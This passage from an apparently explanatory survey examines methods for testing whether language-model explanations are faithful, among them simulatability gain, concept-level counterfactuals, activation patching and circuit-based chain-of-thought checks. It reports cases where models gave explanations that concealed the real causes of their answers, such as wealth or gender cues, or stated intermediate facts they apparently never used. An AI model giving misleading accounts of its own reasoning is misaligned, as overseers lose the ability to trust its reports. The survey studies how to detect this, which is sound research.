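The argument shows that if faithfulness means accuracy about an internal process, the tests don't define it, because the two imaginary models would get the same score even though only one would be faithful. Researchers who define faithfulness in terms of prediction can avoid this conclusion, but they have to reject the definition that Parcalabescu and Frank share with the tests' designers.

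The argument also shows that the tests don't prove faithfulness, and the sum of 36 and 59 suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a logical one. This part of the case is less controversial. Lanham and colleagues said much the same about their own tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that confirming an explanation method is far harder than refuting it. Parcalabescu and Frank object mainly to researchers admitting this and still reporting the score as faithfulness.

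The claim that the tests carry no information doesn't follow. That a test never looks inside a model is a fact about how researchers collected the evidence, and it leaves open what the evidence bears on. A mechanic can learn something about an engine by listening to it with the hood closed. A pass is evidence of faithfulness if faithful explanations pass more often than unfaithful ones:

P(pass | faithful) > P(pass | unfaithful)

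Suppose that 50 out of 100 explanations are faithful and, as Parcalabescu and Frank hold, all faithful explanations pass. If 30 of the 50 unfaithful ones also pass, then 50 of the 80 passing explanations are faithful, so a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 50 to 62.5 percent. The 20 that fail are all unfaithful. A pass would be uninformative only if every unfaithful explanation passed too, and the argument shows only that some *could*.

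Parcalabescu and Frank can't consistently hold that the tests carry no information. If consistency is necessary for faithfulness, then a genuine inconsistency proves that an explanation is unfaithful, which is information about what happened inside the model. If consistency is not necessary, a failure doesn't prove unfaithfulness, but the results are still evidence as long as faithful and unfaithful explanations pass at different rates. Measuring those rates requires explanations that researchers know on other grounds to be faithful or unfaithful.

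The two imaginary models don't change this. No output could tell them apart, but researchers usually have some idea of which processes are likely and can combine that with what they observe. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) does this when it infers errors in a model's carrying from the digits the model gets wrong. A digit that is one too low means the model lost a carry, and a digit that is one too high means it added one that wasn't there. If the model answered 85 instead of 95 to 36 + 59, the paper would infer a lost carry.

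That inference assumes that the model usually adds the digits themselves correctly, which the authors check separately. The inference could easily go wrong for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 85 might come from a poor estimate of the sum's size. A wrong digit is therefore only as good as evidence about the process as the assumption connecting the two. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* makes a similar point about models of natural phenomena. A model can reliably predict a phenomenon without working the same way, so any claim that they share a structure needs other support, such as independent theory.

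More detailed outputs can also distinguish processes that give the same answers. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained scored every candidate sum before choosing one. The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in the midpoint method, but not in the angle method. If the numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the center, where all the slices meet, so it is hard to assign to one slice.

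Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where differences in the scores depend entirely on the distance, to 1, where they don't depend on it. Their example of a midpoint network got 0.17 and their angle network 0.85. They could compute these figures from outputs alone, but they knew what a low figure meant only because they had worked out the midpoint method, and they supported their conclusion with evidence from inside the networks.

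Eftekharizadeh takes one of the strongest positions against behavioral tests, writing, "Behavioral evidence cannot settle this." The claim is limited to whether a model, when it explains an answer, draws on the internal causes of that answer.

In the same study, the sentence citing an expert raised the rate of choosing the wrong option it named by 64 to 68 percentage points across three models. Yet in three of the four models tested, no more than 1.8 percent of explanations gave the expert as the reason. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison of answers with and without the sentence the "sole basis for the causal claim" that the sentence affected the answers. If a faithful explanation has to mention the main causes of an answer, these outputs are enough to show that many of the explanations were unfaithful, without examining any activations.

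### How far the answer and the explanation may differ

Parcalabescu and Frank concede that even examining a model's internals would leave it unclear how far the parameters that produce a faithful explanation may differ from those that produce the answer.

An answer and its explanation will always depend on somewhat different parameters, because writing "95" and writing a sentence about how one got 95 are different tasks. A person who describes how she ties her shoes uses abilities she doesn't need for tying them, and her description can still be accurate. So a difference in parameters doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model could use the same parameters for both tasks and still contradict itself, so shared parameters don't make an explanation faithful either. Their remark about separate parameters shows how consistency could arise without faithfulness,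 but it doesn't provide a standard for judging a particular explanation.

Whether two processes count as different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the angle and midpoint networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of recovering a number from the remainders left when it is divided by several others. One explanation could be faithful to both networks at that level, but not at the level of angles and midpoints.

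The same choice arises for 36 + 59. "I added the two numbers" is true of both the model and a child using the school method. "I worked out the last digit and combined it with a rough estimate" is true only of the model. If the graph is right, "I carried the 1" is true only of the child. Parcalabescu and Frank don't need to choose among these levels to argue that output tests never compare an explanation with the process. A researcher who wants to use the model's internals to show that an explanation is faithful does need to choose one, and to decide how large a mismatch to allow. The researcher must also first understand the graph, which currently takes a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

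## The case that predicting behavior is what faithfulness amounts to

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues answered Parcalabescu and Frank. They wrote that if an experimenter changes part of an input and the model's answer probabilities shift, the experimenter has learned that the model's true reasoning process depends on that part of the input in this context. An explanation can be right or wrong about this dependence, so checking the explanation against it tests faithfulness under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, even if nobody has examined the model's activations.

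The same reply applies to whole criteria as well as single words. Suppose a model reads a patient's record, predicts heart disease, and explains that the patient's age was the deciding factor. This explanation implies that a much younger patient with the same test results might get a different prediction, and that a small change in cholesterol should make no difference. People who ask why the model made its prediction usually want to know things like this. On the predictive view, an explanation that gets these implications right answers their question.

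There is also a practical argument, which Anthropic makes in a post on explaining model behavior. The true causes of a behavior are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly, but anyone who can run the model can check what the explanation implies about related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adopts the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

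One could accept this principle and still think that prediction is only a sign of faithfulness. The stronger view is that faithfulness consists in enabling prediction, and the paper comes close to this view when it calls explanations that allow perfect prediction "perfectly faithful". Other papers use the same kind of measure without making that claim. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the measure as a shift from internal faithfulness toward usefulness.

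### Measuring what an explanation adds

An observer can often predict a model's answers without reading any explanation, so accurate predictions alone say little about the explanation's value. The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measures the improvement:

1. The reference model, which is the model under test, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenters choose a counterfactual, which is a similar question that differs in a few details.
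3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original question, the reference model's answer and the counterfactual. It predicts how the reference model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
5. The reference model answers the counterfactual, and the experimenters score both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same pair of predictions and writes them as *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′) and *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′), where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *x*′ the counterfactual and *e* the explanation. Only the second includes *e*, so any systematic improvement must come from the explanation.

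The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. If *A* is the predictor's accuracy,

NSG = (*A*(with explanation) − *A*(without)) / (1 − *A*(without))

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, for an NSG of about 35 percent. The predictors therefore made about a third fewer errors with the explanations. An NSG of 0 means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means that they made predictions worse.

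The experimenters tested 18 models released in 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each question had two possible answers. Six of the seven datasets were tables, with tasks such as predicting heart disease, a person's income, or whether an employee would leave. The experimenters turned the rows into short descriptions and used as counterfactuals rows that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group of people or another. The experimenters used 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. The results are averages over five predictors.

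Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. NSG ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. It rose with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

This approach also avoids a problem with tests that plant a misleading cue. Those tests detect nothing when a model resists the cue, as newer models increasingly do, even though the model may still explain its ordinary decisions badly. But a change in a patient's test results should affect even a very capable model.

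But the score also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors predicted too many changes. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4 percent of the cases where the reference model's answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18.2 percent. Stronger predictors made fewer such mistakes and gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting a weak predictor's tendency to predict too many changes, which an explanation might do without containing any special knowledge of the model.

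### Self-knowledge or good guessing

Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test whether a model's own explanation helps more, the experimenters replaced it with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations help only because they contain good guesses about plausible criteria, another capable model's explanation should help just as much.

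The table shows NSG with each kind of explanation, averaged over three models per family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

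One case shows how a model's own explanation can predict its behavior better than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, entry-level position, age and education. When asked about an employee with more education and more years at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

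*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small compared with the overall gain. In the table, explanations from another model family achieved 88 to 95 percent of that gain. An outside model given only the question and the answer can apparently produce most of the useful information. Its explanations may well be correct, since models trained on similar text may use similar criteria. But only the remaining 5 to 12 percent of the gain is evidence of self-knowledge, so the full NSG of 35 percent should not be read as a measure of it.

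Even those points have more than one possible source. A model that reasons before answering can draw on its reasoning text when it writes the explanation. This can't fully account for the advantage, because the Gemma models don't reason in this way and still had one. Similarity between models may also contribute. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models better, and that a model predicting itself is the extreme case. The experiment can't rule this out, because the replacement explanations all came from other model families. A near-copy of the reference model might have explained its answers equally well.

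Other evidence suggests that similarity isn't always enough. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model to explain its behavior using a fixed set of examples. As the model's behavior drifted during training, its explanations matched its new behavior better than they matched the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

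### Where explanations still mislead

In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The experimenters call these explanations "highly misleading", though some of the predictors might have been wrong even without reading them.

One came from GPT-5.2, in a Moral Machines dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, the same principle still implied continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Because the stated principle fits the first answer, the experimenters needed the second question to show that GPT-5.2 did not apply it consistently.

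Explanations for these dilemmas were the least helpful, with an average NSG of 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes. They made predictions worse for some models, including Gemma 3 12B, which scored −30.4 percent. Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time, but this doesn't account for most of them. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent, but the measured figure was 35.6 percent.

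The positive result may also depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test on behaviors that researchers had found in ordinary use. Explanations from two Qwen models did not consistently help any of its five predictors beyond what the transcript already provided. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the kinds of tasks may explain why its result differs from the earlier one. A table of patient features gives a model a short list of possible reasons, which may make its answers unusually easy to explain.

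### Comparing real and stated influences

NSG measures whether an explanation helps predict behavior, but not which part of the explanation is right. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) took a more detailed approach, comparing the features of a question that influenced the answer with the ones the explanations implied were influential. They call the match between the two *causal concept faithfulness*. A concept is something like "the candidates' genders" or "the patient's vital signs", and may span several words.

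In their opening example, the researchers ask GPT-3.5 which of two candidates is better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials it chose the woman 74 percent of the time, citing age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender, which implied the false prediction that swapping it would make no difference.

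To apply this idea systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then collected 50 responses to each version. The real effect of a concept *C* is the average change in the model's answer probabilities when *C* takes another value:

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over *c*′ of *D*(*P*(*Y* | *x* with *c*′) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *x*))

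*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. EE, the effect implied by the explanations, is the proportion of explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and changed versions of the question. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. The score is high when explanations cite the concepts with large effects and leave out those with small ones.

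Fifty responses give only a rough estimate of a probability, and a question may contain only three or four concepts. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to all the questions at once, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have both signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The question is who is generally incompetent, and one option is "undetermined". The results for GPT-4o were:

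| Concept | Real effect (CE) | Effect implied by explanations (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks the men were performing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The activity they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model frequently chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous as before. The researchers infer that the mention of wealth contributed to GPT-4o's refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, and that the explanations hid this.

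The correlation between the two columns is −0.5. The published score is −0.34, with a 90 percent interval from −0.92 to 0.28, because the statistical model pulls each question's score toward the others. The interval includes zero, so the score alone is weak evidence, and the mismatch over wealth is more informative. Across 30 questions of this kind, GPT-4o scored 0.56, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.86. Its explanations were often right about which concepts mattered, but wrong in a recognizable way about social identity.

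Changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. In the NSG experiments, applying the method to medical records created a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a patient may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Single changes also miss cases in which two features matter only in combination, so the NSG experiments allow two features to change at once.

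### Faithful with respect to which changes?

These disagreements about method are partly disagreements about which predictions an explanation should get right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this choice part of its definition. An explanation is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it must meet two conditions:

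- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts the effect of each intervention in the family to within ξ. If Δ is the observed change in the model's score for an output and Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity.** The interventions produce situations of a kind the model encountered in training. Otherwise, the result may show only how the model reacts to strange input.

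Suppose an explanation implies that masking the expert's sentence in the planet question will lower the score for "Venus" by 2.0, and the score falls by 1.7. The prediction is off by 0.3, so the explanation meets a tolerance of 0.5 but not one of 0.1. If the model never saw masked text during training, the measurement fails the validity condition, however close the prediction is to the result.

Under this definition, we can't say whether an explanation is faithful until we specify the interventions and the tolerance. The NSG experiments change up to two features, and Matton and colleagues change one concept, but neither sets a tolerance. NSG averages over successes and failures. Matton and colleagues use a correlation, which can be perfect even if an explanation gets the size of every effect wrong, as long as the errors are proportional. An explanation could do well on both measures and still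 be badly wrong about the one intervention a particular user cares about.

The definition applies to explanations that assign numbers to parts of the input or to concepts inside the model, so it doesn't transfer directly to prose such as "The expert influenced me," which doesn't quantify the influence. The definition also doesn't support the paper's claim that chains of thought fail the agreement condition because nothing in training ties the text to the computation. Agreement depends on whether the predictions come true, and the NSG results suggest that text without such a tie can still predict behavior to some extent.

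### Right predictions from a wrong account

The main objection to the predictive view is that an explanation can predict a model's behavior and still misdescribe how the model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 is an example, if the researchers' graph of its addition is right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a related case where a variable inside a model is labeled "sports" but also carries information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label leaves out the information about gender. The paper treats accurate labels as a separate requirement, so even its standard for an interpretable model requires more than correct predictions.

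An explanation might even predict well without describing a process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could predict its own behavior by internally working out the response it would give and reporting the result. A model that did this for several imaginary patients could correctly write, "I would have said no if he were under 40." That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model had access to how it reached its original answer, a property called grounding.

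Defenders of prediction can reply that a wrong explanation usually makes wrong predictions when the inputs are varied enough. Suppose the explanation for the heart disease model cites age, but the model relies on cholesterol. If older patients usually have higher cholesterol, the explanation will predict most answers correctly, but it will fail for an old patient with low cholesterol. GPT-5.2's principle of inaction likewise looked sound until the experimenters swapped the men and the women. On this view, the objection shows only that the test was too narrow, and more varied inputs would fix it.

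This is a good reply to many examples, but it is hard to carry out with the methods above. If age and cholesterol always rise together in the available records, no two real patients will differ in only one of them. An experimenter can invent a patient who does, but that patient may be as implausible as the woman in her thirties. The validity condition limits which patients can be invented, because it excludes inputs unlike those the model has seen.

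Inputs far from the original question also test things the explanation doesn't cover. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from earlier work, in which a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether the model will then say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction wouldn't count against the explanation. In the NSG experiments, explanations from Qwen3-32B improved predictions less as the counterfactuals moved further from the original question. That could mean that the explanations were wrong about the model's broader criteria, or just that they were about one patient rather than patients in general.

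The reply fails completely when two processes give the same outputs for every possible input, as with the two imaginary models in the self-consistency argument. A defender of the strong view can accept this and say the true account and the false one are then equally faithful, since both imply the same answers to anything the model will ever be asked. This position is consistent, but it requires giving up Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

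It also assumes that people will change only the inputs. Developers also retrain models and edit their internal components, and two processes that agree on every input may respond differently when someone alters an intermediate step. The intervention-relative definition allows for this because its family of interventions can include changes to variables inside the model as well as changes to the text. An explanation could then be faithful with respect to every input but fail with respect to internal changes, and an experimenter would have to test the model's internals to find out.

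## The case for tests that look inside the model

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the process that produced the answer, so it seems natural that a test of faithfulness should measure that process. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) accept this definition and argue that tests treating the model as a black box depart from it.

The definition alone doesn't rule out indirect tests, but looking inside the model might settle some questions that outputs leave open. An inserted word such as "blue" may change the answer directly or only by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. The counterfactual test requires the explanation to mention the inserted word in both cases. Bhan and colleagues consider this a defect, because an explanation that cites the other part of the sentence could be right. A researcher who can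 trace the word's effect through the model might be able to tell which happened.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses how internal and behavioral evidence can work together. The two are less separate than the dispute makes them seem. Activation patching, the basic technique for testing what an activation does, still measures its result in the model's outputs, but the experimenter changes something inside the model instead of changing the input text. Researchers must be able to read and alter the model's activations, so for most commercial chatbots only the company can do this work.

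### Moving an activation from one run to another

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the information that lets it complete "The city of Rome is in the country of" with "Italy". The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. The researcher runs the model on the Rome sentence and saves every activation. The model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.90.
2. The researcher runs the model on "The city of Paris is in the country of". The model now favors "France" and gives "Italy" a probability of 0.02.
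3. The researcher runs the Paris sentence again, but at the city's position in, say, layer 5, overwrites the activation with the one saved from the Rome run. The rest of the calculation proceeds as usual, and "Italy" rises to 0.72.

Changing the city's name made a total difference of 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Patching the single activation restored 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 out of that 0.88. This 0.70 is called the indirect effect. The text still contained "Paris", so the rise must have come from the activation.

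The researcher then repeats the third step for other positions and layers. Patching "The city of" has no effect on the answer, because these models process text from left to right and the activations before the city's name are the same in both runs. Patching the last word might have no effect in an early layer, before information about the city has reached that position, but nearly the full effect in a late layer. The results form a grid of positions and layers that shows where the difference between Rome and Paris affects the answer. Patching 40 positions in each of 30 layers would require 1,200 patched runs.

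The grid doesn't show what the activation represents. It might represent the city of Rome, the country of Italy, or the Italian language, and any of these would raise the probability of "Italy". The effect may not be specific to Rome, since Eftekharizadeh warns that an activation from any other run can change a model's output.

The choice of the second run also matters. Instead of swapping words, researchers often add random noise to the model's representation of them. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) compared the two approaches on ComVE, where Gemma-2 2B had to say which of two sentences defies common sense. Swapping the words that made a sentence illogical reversed the model's preference, as it should. Adding noise left the model with a roughly equal preference for both answers, which suggests that the noise had disrupted its ability to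 do the task. Patching an activation from the original run into a noisy run may therefore show only that the activation repairs this damage.

### Whether the answer and the explanation use the same activations

Yeo and colleagues turned patching into a faithfulness score called Causal Faithfulness, or CaF. They make one grid of indirect effects for the answer and another for the explanation. An explanation has many words, so they measure the effect of each patch on every word and take the average. CaF is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

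CaF = 1 − CD(*C*ₑ, *C*ₐ)

Here *C*ₐ is the answer's grid, *C*ₑ is the explanation's, and CD is the cosine distance, which compares the pattern of effects and ignores their overall size. Suppose patching three activations changes the answer's probability by 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If the same patches change the explanation's probability by 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the pattern is identical and CaF is 1. If they change it by 0, 0.1 and 0.3, CaF is 0.1.

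Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP also compares what matters for the answer with what matters for the explanation, but it looks only at the input words. Yeo and colleagues argue that this identifies the important words without showing how the model processes them. Their grid also includes the model's layers, so two outputs that depend on the same word could still get a low score if the model uses that word at different stages of the calculation.

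Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version. The tasks were ComVE, CoS-E and the sentence pairs used in the counterfactual tests, with 100 examples per task. Chat models scored higher in all nine comparisons. Scores ranged from −0.06 for the smallest base model on ComVE to 0.51 for the largest chat model on the same task. Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training tends to make explanations more faithful. However, the prompts may account for part of the gap, because the base models received three worked examples in each prompt and the chat models received none.

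It is also hard to say whether 0.51 is a good score. The same model got 0.61 on the same task when Yeo and colleagues combined the layers and compared only positions, and 0.46 when they compared only layers. A model might well use different layers to pick a letter and to write a paragraph, even if the paragraph is accurate. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously defined what level of detail is enough for faithfulness.

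CaF has a clear advantage over a mention test because nobody has to extract reasons from the explanation or decide whether a paraphrase counts, and it searches every layer and every position from the first changed word onward. But experimenters still choose which words to change. For CoS-E and the sentence pairs, they changed words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for the answer, so a cause that no annotator marked may stay the same in both runs and not show up in the grid.

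The larger problem is that CaF doesn't account for what the explanation claims. For example, the model that chose Venus might write, "The expert's opinion had no influence on me." This is false, but the model could write it only because the prompt mentioned an expert. Patching activations at the expert's sentence could therefore affect both the answer and the denial, which would raise the score. An explanation that omits a cause doesn't necessarily score lower either, since the cause can still affect what the explanation says.

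### Looking for the stated reasons

Bhan and colleagues make the same complaint about scores of this kind and start from the explanation's content instead. Their method, NeuroFaith, has three steps. Another language model extracts the concepts that the explanation cites. The researchers then look for each concept in a *circuit*, which is a selected set of positions and layers that they consider relevant to the answer. Finally, they calculate the share of cited concepts that matter there:

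*F*(*x*, *e*) = (1/*p*) Σ **1**[*I*(*c*ᵢ) > 0]

Here *x* is the input, *e* is the explanation, and *c*₁ to *c*ₚ are the *p* concepts it cites. *I* is a concept's score within the circuit, and the bracket is 1 if that score is positive and 0 otherwise. An explanation that cites four concepts, three of which have positive scores, gets 0.75.

The meaning of *F* depends on how the researchers calculate *I*. In the probing-based version, a concept gets a positive score if they can detect it in at least one activation in the circuit. In the importance-based version, they weaken the concept inside the model and check whether the probability of the answer changes. A model can represent a concept without using it, so only the importance-based version tests whether the concept influenced the answer.

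Bhan and colleagues used probing for questions that need two facts, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model has to link *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman and Bergman to Sweden. If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers look for evidence of him in the activations at the last token of the film's title. They insert each activation into a separate prompt with the question "What is the following?" and check whether the model writes "Ingmar Bergman". Because there is only one concept to find, every explanation scores either 0 or 1.

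The main experiment used 3,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. These are the results for the correct answers:

| Model | Explanation scored as faithful | Right intermediate fact found inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 48.4% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 52.9% |

In another 15 to 20 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, the explanation named the right intermediate fact but the researchers couldn't find that fact in the circuit. They call this the "explainer parrot" pattern. The model may have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden and added Bergman afterwards because people explain such answers that way. A reader would find nothing wrong with the explanation, and the problem would be hard to detect with a behavioral test, since changing the film would change both the country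 and the director.

However, this test can err in both directions. Bhan and colleagues looked at one position in seven layers (layers 11 to 17 in the largest Gemma model) because earlier work had found intermediate facts there. If the model retrieved Bergman elsewhere, or in a form that the separate prompt couldn't reveal, they would have mistaken an accurate explanation for a parroted one. Finding Bergman also doesn't show that the model used this fact to answer. A film's title could activate a representation of its director while the model gets the country directly from the title. Bhan and colleagues call detection "a strong indication" of importance, which seems fair for a question that is hard to answer without the intermediate fact.

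The extraction step appears more reliable. Qwen3-32B, the model that picked out the intermediate facts, was right 99.5 percent of the time when given complete reasoning chains. Faithfulness scores based on a different extractor, Phi-4, correlated with the original scores at about 0.9.

For the importance-based version, Bhan and colleagues asked models to sort news articles by topic and contract clauses by type. They represented a concept such as "financial markets" as a direction **c** in the model's activations, calculated by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They then subtracted this direction from the activation *h* at the end of the text in growing amounts:

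*h* ← *h* − λ**c**, with λ rising from 0 to 1

The concept's importance is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to the results, *P*(answer) = β₀ + β₁λ, or zero if the slope isn't statistically significant. If weakening "financial markets" lowers the probability of "business" from 0.90 to 0.60, the slope is about −0.30. The formula for *F*, as printed, counts only positive values, so it would exclude this concept even though the concept clearly supported the answer. The calculations may use the opposite sign, but the paper doesn't state this.

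Average scores for correct answers ranged from 53.0 percent, for Gemma-2 27B on contracts, to 96.0 percent, for Gemma-2 9B on news. Gemma-2 27B scored 74.0 percent on news, so larger size didn't reliably raise scores.

These percentages cover only some of the reasons an explanation might give. The concepts come from a fixed list for each dataset, and the researchers kept only those they could detect reasonably well in at least one layer. They also checked the explanation for a concept only if the article or clause contained it. The test therefore doesn't penalize an explanation for inventing a reason, such as a bankruptcy the article never mentions.

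### A perfect score for an incomplete explanation

NeuroFaith checks whether the cited concepts are causes, but not whether the explanation cites all the causes. Imagine a model that recommends rejecting a loan application and writes, "The applicant has a low income and has missed several payments." Researchers weaken three concepts inside the model and find these effects:

| Concept | Fall in the probability of "reject" | Cited in the explanation |
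|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.15 | Yes |
| Missed payments | 0.10 | Yes |
| Applicant's neighborhood | 0.40 | No |

Both cited concepts matter, so *F* = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. But the explanation leaves out the largest cause, and the two it names account for only 0.25 of the combined 0.65, or about 38 percent. An explanation that cited only the missed payments would also score 1. Both explanations are unfaithful under the definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which requires an explanation to include all the causally important factors.

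A behavioral test could catch this omission, because a test like Matton and colleagues' starts from a list of the concepts in the question, whether or not the explanation cites them. If editing the application had produced the same three effects, and the explanations always cited income and missed payments but never the neighborhood, the correlation between the concepts' real and stated influence would be about −0.99.

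Internal tests could narrow this gap. In the classification experiments, Bhan and colleagues already have a direction for each concept on their list, so they could also weaken the concepts an explanation doesn't cite and lower its score when one of them affects the prediction. They would still miss any cause that isn't on the list.

### Comparing written reasoning with traced circuits

A chain of thought may contain dozens of claims, so checking them one at a time would be slow. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, instead calculate a single distance between the written reasoning and the computation behind it. They use graphs of the kind that Anthropic's researchers drew for 36 + 59, but smaller and without a person to interpret them:

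1. They select a few important words or pieces of words in each sentence of the reasoning. They favor those where the model was uncertain and where a replacement would greatly change the sentence or what follows.
2. They trace which internal features at the selected words contributed to the model's prediction at the last of them. This gives one circuit per sentence.
3. A small neural network compresses each circuit into a list of numbers, which serves as the internal description of the sentence. The external description is the average of the model's activations in layer 15 as it processes the sentence.
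4. They link the sentences into two graphs, one based on the internal descriptions and one on the external ones. Each sentence connects to the next, and also to later sentences with similar descriptions.
5. They calculate how far apart the two graphs are. A large distance counts as evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

The distance in the last step is

*s* = min over π of Σ [α(*A*₁(*i*, *j*) − *A*₂(*k*, *l*))² + (1 − α)‖*X*₁(*i*) − *X*₂(*k*)‖²] π(*i*, *k*) π(*j*, *l*)

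*X* contains the descriptions of the sentences, *A* contains the strengths of the links between them, and the numbers 1 and 2 label the two graphs. The matching π pairs sentences across the graphs so that the total is as small as possible. The first term compares the links, the second compares the descriptions, and α sets their relative weight. The experiments used an α of 0.4 or 0.5.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on chains of thought by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from four datasets that cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. People had labeled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how often each approach agreed with the labels.

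| Dataset | Circuit-guided distance | Best test that edits the reasoning | Another model judging the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 67.8% | 61.1% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 46.4% | 70.2% |

The advantage is smaller on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On LogicQA, the circuit-guided method scored 60.8 and the judging model 59.4.

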